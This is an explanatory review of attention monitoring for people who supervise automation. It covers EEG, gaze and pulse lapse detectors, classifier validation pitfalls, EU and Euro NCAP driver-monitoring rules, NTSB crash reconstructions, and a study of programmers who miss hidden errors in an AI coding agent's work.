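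A higher index was also associated with slower responses. Bjegojević and colleagues suggest that the index may reflect the effort of staying attentive, or engagement with the other tasks rather than the one they timed. When they combined several measures to predict how many changes people missed, response speed and variability were useful, but the index did not significantly improve the prediction. However, they averaged the EEG over blocks of about five and a half minutes, which could have hidden short lapses.

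The right response depends on the cause. A tired pilot may need a break and an overloaded one may need help, while a pilot who has lost track of the situation needs information. Hamann and Carstengerdes argue that an uncertain signal might be good enough for a system that only warns the pilot. A system that takes over the aircraft would need to be much more accurate, because a false alarm could disrupt the flight and other traffic.

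### Wearing the sensors at work

Blinks, jaw movements and loose electrodes can produce voltages large enough to hide the brain's signal. In their 2021 experiment, Gouraud and colleagues had to exclude one person who kept tapping a foot, clenching their jaw and moving their arms. Researchers often inspect and clean EEG recordings afterwards, but an alarm would have to clean them automatically within seconds. Heartbeat and breathing also affect fNIRS, because they change blood flow whether or not the brain is more active.

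EEG often needs calibration for each person, according to *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, a 2026 review. One calibration may not last, because electrodes rarely go back in exactly the same place. Alpha activity can also drift from day to day, as Baldwin and colleagues found.

In Smith and colleagues' experiment, the EEG electrodes needed wet contact with the scalp and often took longer to put on than any other sensor. Newer designs build electrodes into headbands, headphones or earpieces, which would be easier to wear through a shift. But many of these put the electrodes on the forehead or around the ears, while the most promising results for alpha and the engagement index come from the top and back of the head.

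Uncomfortable equipment could also change the behavior it is supposed to measure. In the 2021 drone experiment, unrelated thoughts did not increase steadily over the session. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that discomfort from the EEG cap or interruptions from the beeps may have kept drawing people back to the task.

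## Combining signals into an automatic detector

On its own, each of these signals separates lapses from attentive periods only weakly, so researchers often combine several. If two signals have independent errors and their scores follow bell curves, the best combination has an effect size of:

combined *d* = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂²)

The combined effect size of independent signals is the square root of the sum of their squared effect sizes. In separate experiments, Gouraud and colleagues found effect sizes of 0.30 for pupil size, 0.27 for alpha power and 0.36 for the brain's response to beeps. Together, these would give an effect size of 0.54, or an AUC of about 0.65. Reaching an AUC of 0.90 would take about 37 independent signals as informative as pupil size. Combining real signals usually adds less than the formula suggests because they overlap. For example, drowsiness can change the pupils, blinking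 and alpha power at the same time.

Researchers usually combine signals with a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples how to weigh them. A classifier can find patterns that a simple formula would miss, but it can also learn coincidences. Several choices in building one can also make its performance look better than it is.

### From recordings to a classifier

The first choice is which labels to train the detector on. Most researchers use answers to thought probes, but some label each part of a recording with the task they had assigned at the time. *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals* did this with drivers who wore a wristband on real roads. The labels recorded whether the driver was, for example, relaxing in a parked car, driving manually, or supervising the automation while looking where a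 script directed. The wristband measured movement as well as pulse and sweating, so a classifier could recognize manual driving from the driver's arm movements. High accuracy on such labels would be weak evidence that the classifier could tell whether the driver was following what the car was doing.

Researchers then cut the recording into windows. *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Attentional States and Driving Styles in Simulated Driving* (Zhu and Lin, 2026) used the 5, 10, 15 or 20 seconds before each thought probe. This gives only one window per answer, so many EEG studies cut a long stretch into many short windows with the same label. Neighboring windows resemble each other because electrodes shift slowly and people gradually relax or tire. If researchers split the windows randomly between training and testing, the classifier can do well by recognizing which stretch a window came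 from.

White and Power (2023), in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, showed how large this effect can be. They reanalyzed EEG from 15 people who had watched film clips chosen to evoke different emotions, and cut each clip into 185 one-second windows. With a random split, a classifier distinguished negative from neutral clips with 90.9 percent accuracy. After they swapped the labels of half the clips at random, so that the labels no longer indicated emotion, accuracy was still 92.1 percent. When they kept all the windows from a clip together in the split, accuracy with the swapped labels was no better than chance.

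The effect is sometimes smaller. In *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of fNIRS classifiers, keeping neighboring trials together lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points on average, and most of that drop came from a few tasks. Filtering had already removed much of the slow drift from the signals.

The next step is to reduce each window to features, which are numbers such as average pupil size, blink count or alpha power. Researchers may start with thousands of features and keep the most promising. If they choose them using all the data, including the test data, the measured accuracy can be meaningless. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, illustrate this with 60 artificial cases that have random labels and 10,000 random features. Picking the best features before splitting the data gave an accuracy of 93.3 percent, while picking them from the training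 data alone gave 51.7 percent, about what guessing would give. Even rescaling the features with an average taken from all the data can leak information from the test data into training, which raised accuracy from 82.5 to 88.3 percent in another of their constructed examples.

Researchers usually train several classifiers and compare them. If they pick the best one by its score on the test data, that score tends to overstate its accuracy, because it partly reflects luck. Baygin and colleagues calculate that if 50 classifiers each have a true accuracy of 86 percent, the best score among them on 200 test cases will average 91.2 percent. Zhu and Lin compared 168 combinations of seven sensor sets, six types of classifier and four window lengths. The best combination flagged 162 of 371 windows before reports of unrelated thought (44 percent) and 184 of 542 attentive windows (34 percent). Its accuracy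 averaged across the two kinds of window was only 55 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. An alarm would have raised the estimated chance of unrelated thought from 41 to 47 percent. The participants were driving manually, so a supervisor's signals might be different.

### Testing the classifier and setting a threshold

Researchers need to choose which data to keep out of training based on how they plan to use the classifier. A detector meant for new supervisors needs to be tested on people whose data was not used in training, because signals such as EEG vary enough between people to help identify them. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) warns that this biometric information can leak from training into testing.

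Suppose one volunteer reports unrelated thoughts in 80 percent of answers and another in 20 percent. A classifier that can tell the two volunteers apart could flag every window from the first and none from the second. It would be right 80 percent of the time without detecting any changes in either volunteer's attention.

*Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* (Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues, 2026) warns that several studies have tested classifiers on people who were also in the training data. One of these studies recorded EEG from 14 people watching educational videos and reported an AUC of 0.88. When Bodonhelyi and colleagues used the same dataset but tested on people who were not in the training data, their best AUC was 0.59. The dataset contains about 900 windows per person, so similarities between neighboring windows may also have inflated the original figure.

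Some of the difference could be a real benefit, since a classifier that has learned one supervisor's habits may work better for that supervisor. Researchers can measure this benefit fairly by training on one session and testing on another from the same person. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends splitting each person's data by session or block for this reason.

How researchers split the data can also change which classifier looks best. Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, analyzed EEG from 74 people doing memory tasks. Accuracy differed between splits by up to 12.7 percent for one type of classifier and 30.4 percent for another. They cite a review in which only a quarter of studies gave specific details of how they split their data.

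The last step is to set the threshold for an alarm. *Tests of a New Drowsiness Characterization and Monitoring System* tried every threshold from 0 to 10 on an eye-based drowsiness scale and chose the one that best predicted slow responses. That threshold had a hit rate of 72 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. These figures are probably optimistic, because they come from the same data used to choose the threshold. *Toward Real-Time Detection of Intravenous Infiltration Using a Low-Cost Strain-Sensing Patch*, which describes a medical sensor, has the same problem. It calls its figure of about 1.2 false alarms an hour a "development-stage estimate" because the same recordings had helped to set the threshold.

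### A benchmark of 14 datasets

Kuvar, Kam and colleagues' 2023 review of 42 studies, *Detecting When the Mind Wanders Off Task in Real-time*, found that classifiers using gaze typically did better than those using other signals, and that combining sensors brought no clear advantage. But the studies used such different methods and measures of success that the review could not rank their results precisely.

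Bodonhelyi and colleagues addressed this by running 13 model types on 14 datasets, with person-independent tests throughout. The sensors ranged from EEG caps and laboratory eye-trackers to ordinary webcams. Participants watched lectures, read, listened, or did laboratory attention tasks such as the digit task, but none supervised an automated system. The results therefore show how well these methods detect task-unrelated thought in learners, and performance in a cockpit or control room could be better or worse.

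Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines the hit rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1, but the F1 of a useless one depends on how common lapses are. If 40 percent of windows are lapses, a detector that flags 40 percent of windows at random has a precision and a hit rate of 0.40, so its F1 is also 0.40. Bodonhelyi and colleagues use this as the chance level. A detector that flags every window has a higher F1 of 0.57, because its hit rate is 1 and its precision is still 0.40.

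The table below gives the median scores across datasets, taking the model with the highest F1 on each dataset. The scores for flagging everything are based on the share of lapses implied by the published results.

| Sensor | Datasets | F1 of best model | F1 from flagging everything | AUC of that model | Range of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 7 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.50–0.89 |
| Video of the face | 3 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.33–0.60 |
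| Eye-tracking | 5 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.48–0.68 |
| Pulse and skin signals | 1 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.65 | – |
| Video, gaze and body signals combined | 1 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.44 | – |

One dataset supplied data for all four of the non-EEG rows, so the numbers of datasets add up to more than 14.

The F1 scores are little better than flagging everything would achieve. For example, Bodonhelyi and colleagues describe an F1 of 0.54 on EEG recorded during university lectures as 28 percent above chance and evidence of "meaningful predictive capability". Flagging every window would have scored 0.53, and the model's AUC was 0.55. On a visual search task, the best EEG model caught 98 percent of lapses, but its AUC of 0.51 suggests it did so by flagging almost everything.

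The highest AUC, 0.89, came from EEG during the digit task. That dataset included only 12 people, and the researchers kept about a tenth of the data for testing, so the result depends on one or two people. The researchers repeated the runs with different random settings, but this does not reduce the uncertainty because the test people stayed the same. Choosing the best of many models for each dataset also inflates the scores somewhat.

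The lowest AUC, 0.33, is odd because it means the model usually gave lapses lower scores than attentive windows, yet its yes-or-no decisions were right 60 percent of the time. The model may have calculated the scores and decisions separately, as some versions of this type of model do.

Combining sensors did not help in the benchmark, but the evidence comes from a single dataset of 66 people watching a lecture. In the study that collected the data, testing on each person in turn gave an F1 of 0.58 for the combined sensors and at most 0.50 for any single sensor, but flagging every window would also have scored about 0.58.

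Bodonhelyi and colleagues also tried using windows recorded just after people reported a lapse. On their own eye-tracking data, this raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.77. They suggest the classifier detected people returning to the material. However, only the lapse windows came from just after a report, so the classifier may have learned to recognize someone who had just pressed a key. A supervisor who has not noticed a lapse would not report it.

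*Gaze-based detection of mind wandering during audio-guided panorama viewing* (Kwok, Kiefer and colleagues, 2024) reports better results. Its classifier achieved an AUC of at least 0.80 from one-second windows of gaze in 27 people, and was then validated on new data from another 31. The participants were listening to descriptions of a city view. These descriptions partly indicate what the listener should be looking at, which may be harder to specify for a supervisor with many displays to check.

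### What the detector learns

A detector trained on thought reports learns to predict the reports, including their errors. If people sometimes report unrelated thoughts because they have just made a mistake, a classifier with data on the mistake may predict the report without detecting anything about what they were thinking beforehand. Random errors in the reports, by contrast, make a detector look less accurate than it is. If a tenth of the reports were wrong, a detector that identified people's thoughts perfectly would appear to be right only 90 percent of the time.

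Training such a detector on more reports of unrelated thoughts would not make it detect lost awareness. Suppose 40 of 100 drivers watching Amre and Steelman's highway video report unrelated thoughts. At the rates found in that experiment, about 32 of them would miss the reversed road signs, as would 30 of the other 60. A detector that reproduced the reports perfectly would flag only 32 of the 62 drivers who missed the signs, and would wrongly flag 8 of the 38 who noticed them.

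Researchers can instead train a detector on tests of knowledge, as Smith and colleagues did with SAGAT scores, but these labels take longer to collect. The educational datasets offer little help, because only one of the 14 includes a measure of what people understood.

### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose a detector has a hit rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 30 percent. If its scores follow bell curves, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.77, better than every median in the benchmark. The share of its alarms that are correct also depends on *p*, the share of windows that contain a lapse:

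share of alarms correct = 0.70*p* / (0.70*p* + 0.30(1 − *p*))

If 30 percent of windows are lapses, which is about how often learners report unrelated thoughts, then 1,000 windows contain 300 lapses. The detector catches 210 of them and wrongly flags 210 of the 700 attentive windows, so half of its alarms are correct.

Lost awareness is probably much rarer than unrelated thought. If only 50 of 1,000 windows are lapses, the detector catches 35 of them and wrongly flags 285 of the other 950 windows, so only about 11 percent of its alarms are correct. A system that made a decision every 10 seconds would raise about 13 correct alarms and 103 false ones an hour. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Post-Fall Lying Posture Using a Low-Resolution Infrared Sensor*, which tested a fall detector for home care, describes roughly 100 alerts an hour as a rate at which users mute a system and then ignore it.

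With the same bell curves, raising the threshold until the false-alarm rate fell to 1 percent would lower the hit rate to about 10 percent. The system would then raise three or four false alarms an hour and catch about two of the 18 windows with lapses.

### Waiting for several flags in a row

Another way to reduce false alarms is to sound an alarm only after the detector has flagged several windows. Suppose the system divides each hour into 120 blocks of 30 seconds, each containing three 10-second windows. For simplicity, suppose also that lapses fill 5 percent of the blocks completely and do not occur in the others. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance of three false flags in an attentive block is 0.30³, or 2.7 percent, and the chance of three correct flags during a lapse is 0.70³, or about 34 percent.

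| Rule | Errors | Correct alarms per hour | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three windows flagged | Independent | 4.7 | 24.6 | 16% |
| All three flagged | Independent | 2.1 | 3.1 | 40% |
| All three flagged | Same decision throughout the block half the time | 3.1 | 18.6 | 14% |
| All three flagged | Same decision throughout every block | 4.2 | 34.2 | 11% |

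If errors are independent, requiring three flags raises the share of correct alarms from 11 to 40 percent. But the system then misses about four of the six lapses each hour and cannot give a warning until 30 seconds have passed. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels half a mile in that time.

Most of the gain disappears if errors tend to repeat. In the third row, the detector makes one decision for the whole block half the time, and only 14 percent of its alarms are correct. If it always did so, the extra flags would add no information, and alarms would be less frequent only because the system would make one decision every 30 seconds instead of every 10.

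Errors are likely to repeat because neighboring windows share the same loose electrode, lighting and tired eyes, which is also why random splits inflate test results. Errors can also cluster over longer periods. In *Temporal Divergence of True and False Alarms in Pediatric Nocturnal Seizure Monitoring*, false alarms were concentrated in the early morning, possibly because the children were waking up. Real seizures also occurred then, so a stricter morning threshold could have missed some of them. A detector for supervisors might have similar trouble late in a shift, when tiredness could cause both false alarms and real lapses.

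The right number of flags also depends on how long lapses last, which is uncertain. Zhu and Lin cite estimates ranging from a few seconds to about 10 minutes for episodes of unrelated thought. A detector that waits 30 seconds before warning the supervisor would miss the shortest episodes. In the longest, it could wait for many more flags, but the process would have more time to change before the warning.

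## Attention monitoring in cars and control rooms

Carmakers' systems detect signs a camera can see directly, such as closed eyes or a long look away from the road, and carmakers have mostly avoided trying to detect wandering thoughts. Since July 7, 2026, every new car and van in the EU has had to include a system that warns distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026).

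### What the EU rule requires

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) require the system to time how long the driver looks at the lower part of the cabin, which starts 30 degrees below eye level and typically includes the driver's lap and the gear shifter. By default, this zone excludes the roof, anything more than 55 degrees to either side, and the windshield and windows plus a 10-degree margin around them. A driver could therefore stare out of a side window without triggering a required warning.

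At 50 km/h or more, the warning must come within 3.5 seconds, in which time a car at 130 km/h travels about 126 meters. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Carmakers may add 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions that they have declared in advance.

In the approval test, at least one driver stares at points such as a knee, the gear shifter and the center screen. If no warning comes, the tester repeats the look, and the car fails if the system misses the same point twice more. The test counts only missed warnings. The rule requires carmakers to minimize false alarms but sets no limit on them.

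For people who supervise automation, an exemption matters more than the time limits. The warning is allowed to switch off automatically while the car controls its own steering and speed, if the driver-assistance system has "an appropriate driver monitoring system". The annexes do not define "appropriate".

### What Euro NCAP adds

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, sets more demanding criteria. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) gives carmakers up to 25 points for driver monitoring, with up to 15 for detecting distraction and phone use and up to 10 for detecting drivers who are impaired, asleep or unresponsive.

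| Driver's state | EU distraction rule | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | 3.5 s at 50 km/h or more, 6 s from 20 km/h | 3 to 4 s |
| Repeated short looks away | No requirement | 10 s in total within 30 s |
| Looking at a phone | Only in the lower zone | Several positions, including high on the steering wheel |
| Drowsiness | A separate EU rule | Above 7 on a nine-point sleepiness scale |
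| Eyes closed | No requirement | 1 to 2 s for a microsleep, 3 s for sleep |
| Task-unrelated thought | Optional | No test |

Euro NCAP also awards points if the car responds to danger sooner when the driver is looking away. The collision warning or automatic braking must start at least 200 milliseconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver. At 60 mph, a car travels about 18 feet in that time. Mistaking an attentive driver for a distracted one does little harm, because the driver would notice the change only if a collision threatened.

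Neither set of criteria tests for task-unrelated thought. The EU rule lets carmakers add warnings for "cognitive distraction" but gives no method for detecting it. A driver who watches the road while planning a vacation would satisfy both sets, and so would many of the Volvo drivers who crashed while watching the road. The same approach may spread beyond Europe, since GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) lists a proposed UN regulation based on the EU rule, along with a separate draft on drowsiness.

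### Two crashes that monitoring did not prevent

Two fatal crashes in the United States show how a gaze-tracking system can miss an inattentive driver. Both involved Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on approved highways while the driver watches the road with their hands off the wheel. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze, and the system warns drivers who look away for five seconds continuously. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs what the cameras recorded.

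In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a Ford traveling at about 75 mph hit a stationary Honda and killed its driver. During the last five seconds, the Ford driver looked at the center screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and glanced at the road after each look, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance restarted the driver-monitoring system's timer, so the system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, although he later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

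That total exceeds Euro NCAP's limit of 10 seconds in 30, so a system built to its criteria would probably have flagged him, unless he had looked at the road long enough in between to reset the count. A system built to the EU's time limits might not have flagged him, because the EU rule requires the timer to ignore only glances at the road of up to 50 milliseconds. Carmakers decide whether it also ignores longer ones.

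But another warning might not have prevented the crash. The driver had received a warning eight seconds before impact and was looking at the screen again within about three seconds. The Honda may also have been hard to see. A driver ahead of the Ford narrowly avoided it and did not recall seeing any lights on it.

In Philadelphia the following month, a Ford traveling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit two stopped cars and killed both drivers. The NTSB found that the Ford driver was impaired by alcohol or drugs and had probably been using her phone. The system had recorded her looking toward the windshield for the last five seconds before impact. An image from two seconds before impact showed her holding a rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel.

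Investigators then had another person sit in the same position in a similar car and look at a phone held there. The system consistently classified this as looking at the windshield. It could estimate the direction of the driver's gaze, but could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at something in front of it. Euro NCAP's phone tests now include similar positions.

The NTSB lists mind wandering as an unintentional form of disengagement, but the minimum requirements it recommends for US cars would not detect a driver who is watching the road and thinking about something else. Under those requirements, monitoring systems would detect when short looks away from the road add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and time alerts to reduce how long drivers look away.

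### Learning to satisfy the sensor

Alerts can change how drivers behave without making them more aware of the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, followed 14 people for a month as they got used to Tesla's Autopilot. Their cars checked for attention by measuring the driver's force on the steering wheel. IIHS reported in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that about half of the alerts came when drivers had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently weren't moving it enough.

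Drivers usually ended an alert by nudging the wheel, on average within about three seconds. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent, while the rate at which alerts escalated fell by 64 percent. Drivers may have learned how long they could wait before responding. They may also have become quicker to return their attention to the road, but a driver can nudge the wheel without doing so, just as a train driver can press a vigilance pedal without paying attention.

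Passing a camera's check without looking up is harder, but the San Antonio driver passed one with brief glances, whether or not he meant to. Some drivers may also become inattentive soon after they start using automation. In a four-week trial of a similar system, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* found that people paid less attention to the road when using the system than when driving manually. One of the three groups was often distracted from the start of the trial, possibly because these drivers spent so much time in conditions where the system performed well.

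Changing the automation may work better than adding alerts. The NTSB cites research in which drivers stayed more engaged when they could share the steering with the system, although the car then stayed less precisely centered in its lane.

### Cues for a mission commander

A simulated military command center illustrates how gaze monitoring might work in a control room. In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), 25 military students protected a convoy while three computer-simulated operators flew drones to search for missiles. An eye-tracker monitored where each student looked on the main map display. If a student's gaze suggested that they had not noticed an important change within three seconds, the display showed a message, changed a color or flashed a red box.

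Each student did one session with these cues and one without. The researchers scored performance mainly on how much damage the convoy avoided, but also on how quickly the mission ended and how many late air strikes the student reported. Overall, scores were significantly higher with the cues, but the improvement appeared only among students who did the session without cues first.

Practice could explain this pattern even if the cues helped everyone. If the cues and practice each add 5 points, students who get the cues in their second session improve by 10 points. Students who get them in their first session score the same both times, because they have only the cues to help them in the first session and only practice in the second. Alternatively, the cues may help only people who already know the task, as Jei and colleagues suggest. Students who had the cues first might also have learned where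 to look and kept looking there without them.

The paper's abstract also states that longer and more frequent looks at critical areas were associated with worse performance, but the results section does not report that correlation. It shows that students looked at the convoy's health bar for longer without the cues (a median of 19.0 seconds, compared with 13.2 with them). The bar falls when the convoy is under attack, so students who were doing badly had more reason to watch it. Poor performance may therefore have caused the extra looking.

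Better scores do not show that the system detected lost awareness. The researchers did not test what the students knew. A student could have learned of a change from another display, or looked at the right place and still misunderstood the change. A message that the enemy has destroyed a drone is also useful to almost any commander, even one following the mission closely. Researchers could test whether monitoring gaze added anything by showing another group the same messages regardless of where they looked.

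The cues also did not significantly shorten the time students took to make a decision after an interruption. A shorter time might have suggested that they were regaining their picture of the mission sooner. Only 12 percent of the students reported noticing the cues. Some described acting on the messages, so others may have read them without realizing that the messages depended on gaze.

### Who the camera works for

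The researchers could not calibrate the eye-tracker for two of the 25 students, who therefore lost their session with the cues. In a car, the same failure could leave a driver without protection.

Differences in people's eyes can affect accuracy even when the camera tracks the eyes correctly. Suppose a system treats an eyelid opening of less than 5 millimeters as a sign of drowsiness. A driver whose eyes are normally open 12 millimeters would have to lower their eyelids by 58 percent to trigger it, but one whose eyes are normally open 6 millimeters would trigger it after a drop of 17 percent. Comparing each driver with their own normal opening would reduce this difference, although a driver who is already tired at the start of a trip would give a misleading baseline.

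Euro NCAP requires systems to work for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimeters, for all skin tones, and for drivers from their teens to age 80. They must also work when the driver wears a face mask or clear glasses. If a hat, a long fringe or thick eyelash makeup stops the system from working, the car only has to inform the driver.

The EU's approval test is less demanding because, by default, its test drivers wear no glasses, hat or mask and have no beard. Carmakers must also provide evidence from tests with a representative sample of drivers. But neither the EU nor Euro NCAP limits how much accuracy may differ between groups, so a system could meet the general requirements and still give some people many more false alarms than others.

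Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) allows the organization to withhold points if an evaluation on real roads reveals serious problems with driver acceptance. This could discourage excessive alarms, but a road test with only a few drivers might not reveal that these alarms affect one group more than another.

### Who sees the recordings

The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* reports that the cabin camera has also raised privacy concerns. The European Commission's rule prohibits the distraction-warning system from identifying the driver. It may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, and it must operate within a closed loop.

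These restrictions can conflict with the needs of crash investigators. The NTSB could reconstruct the San Antonio driver's glances only because Ford's system had stored them. Ford also collected gaze and alert data from a limited number of randomly selected cars. Drivers had to agree to share data before they first used BlueCruise, but they could opt out later and keep using the system. The NTSB wants US regulators to require cars with partial automation to record alerts and monitoring faults, so that investigators do not depend on what a manufacturer chooses to keep.

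Another problem with continuous monitoring at work is that an employer may want to use the recordings to judge staff. *GazeCopilot (2025)* describes a tool that uses programmers' eye movements to help AI make code more readable. The paper warns that gaze data can reveal people's intentions, emotional states and current tasks, and it recommends processing the data locally and asking for explicit consent. But employees may not feel free to refuse. Those who expect to be disciplined for looking away may also keep their eyes on the display without following the process.

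### Supervising AI agents

Programmers increasingly delegate work to AI agents that write and test code on their own. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes these programmers as supervisors who set the direction, track progress and evaluate the results. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether sensors could reveal when such supervision fails.

Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had an error but passed the checks. Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured heart activity and breathing.

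Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had results. They usually did not suspect the errors they missed. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Heart and breathing measures did not reliably distinguish the errors people fixed from those they missed. Across all participants, eye fixations were less frequent in tasks where people fixed the error (147 per minute) than in tasks where they missed it (167 per minute). But the 16 people who fixed one error and missed the other made about 7 more fixations per minute in the task where they fixed it. A detector trained on the whole group could therefore learn a pattern that is the opposite of the one a particular person shows. The increase within individuals became uncertain once the researchers accounted for task duration and other differences.

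Time spent on the task was a better indicator of whether people had fixed the hidden error, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed it and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Part of the difference may be the time it took to correct the code. People who fixed the error also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62 percent versus 43 percent), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A system that treated inactivity as a lapse could therefore interrupt the most careful supervisors.

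In 65 of the 71 tasks, people tried to check the agent's work beyond running the required checks, but often they only repeated a supplied example or asked the agent to look again. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that exposed the error, but in five of those they failed to recognize what it meant, much as some pilots had looked at the wrong autopilot mode without acting.

An obvious failure may make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task just before had failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the decline as only suggestive.
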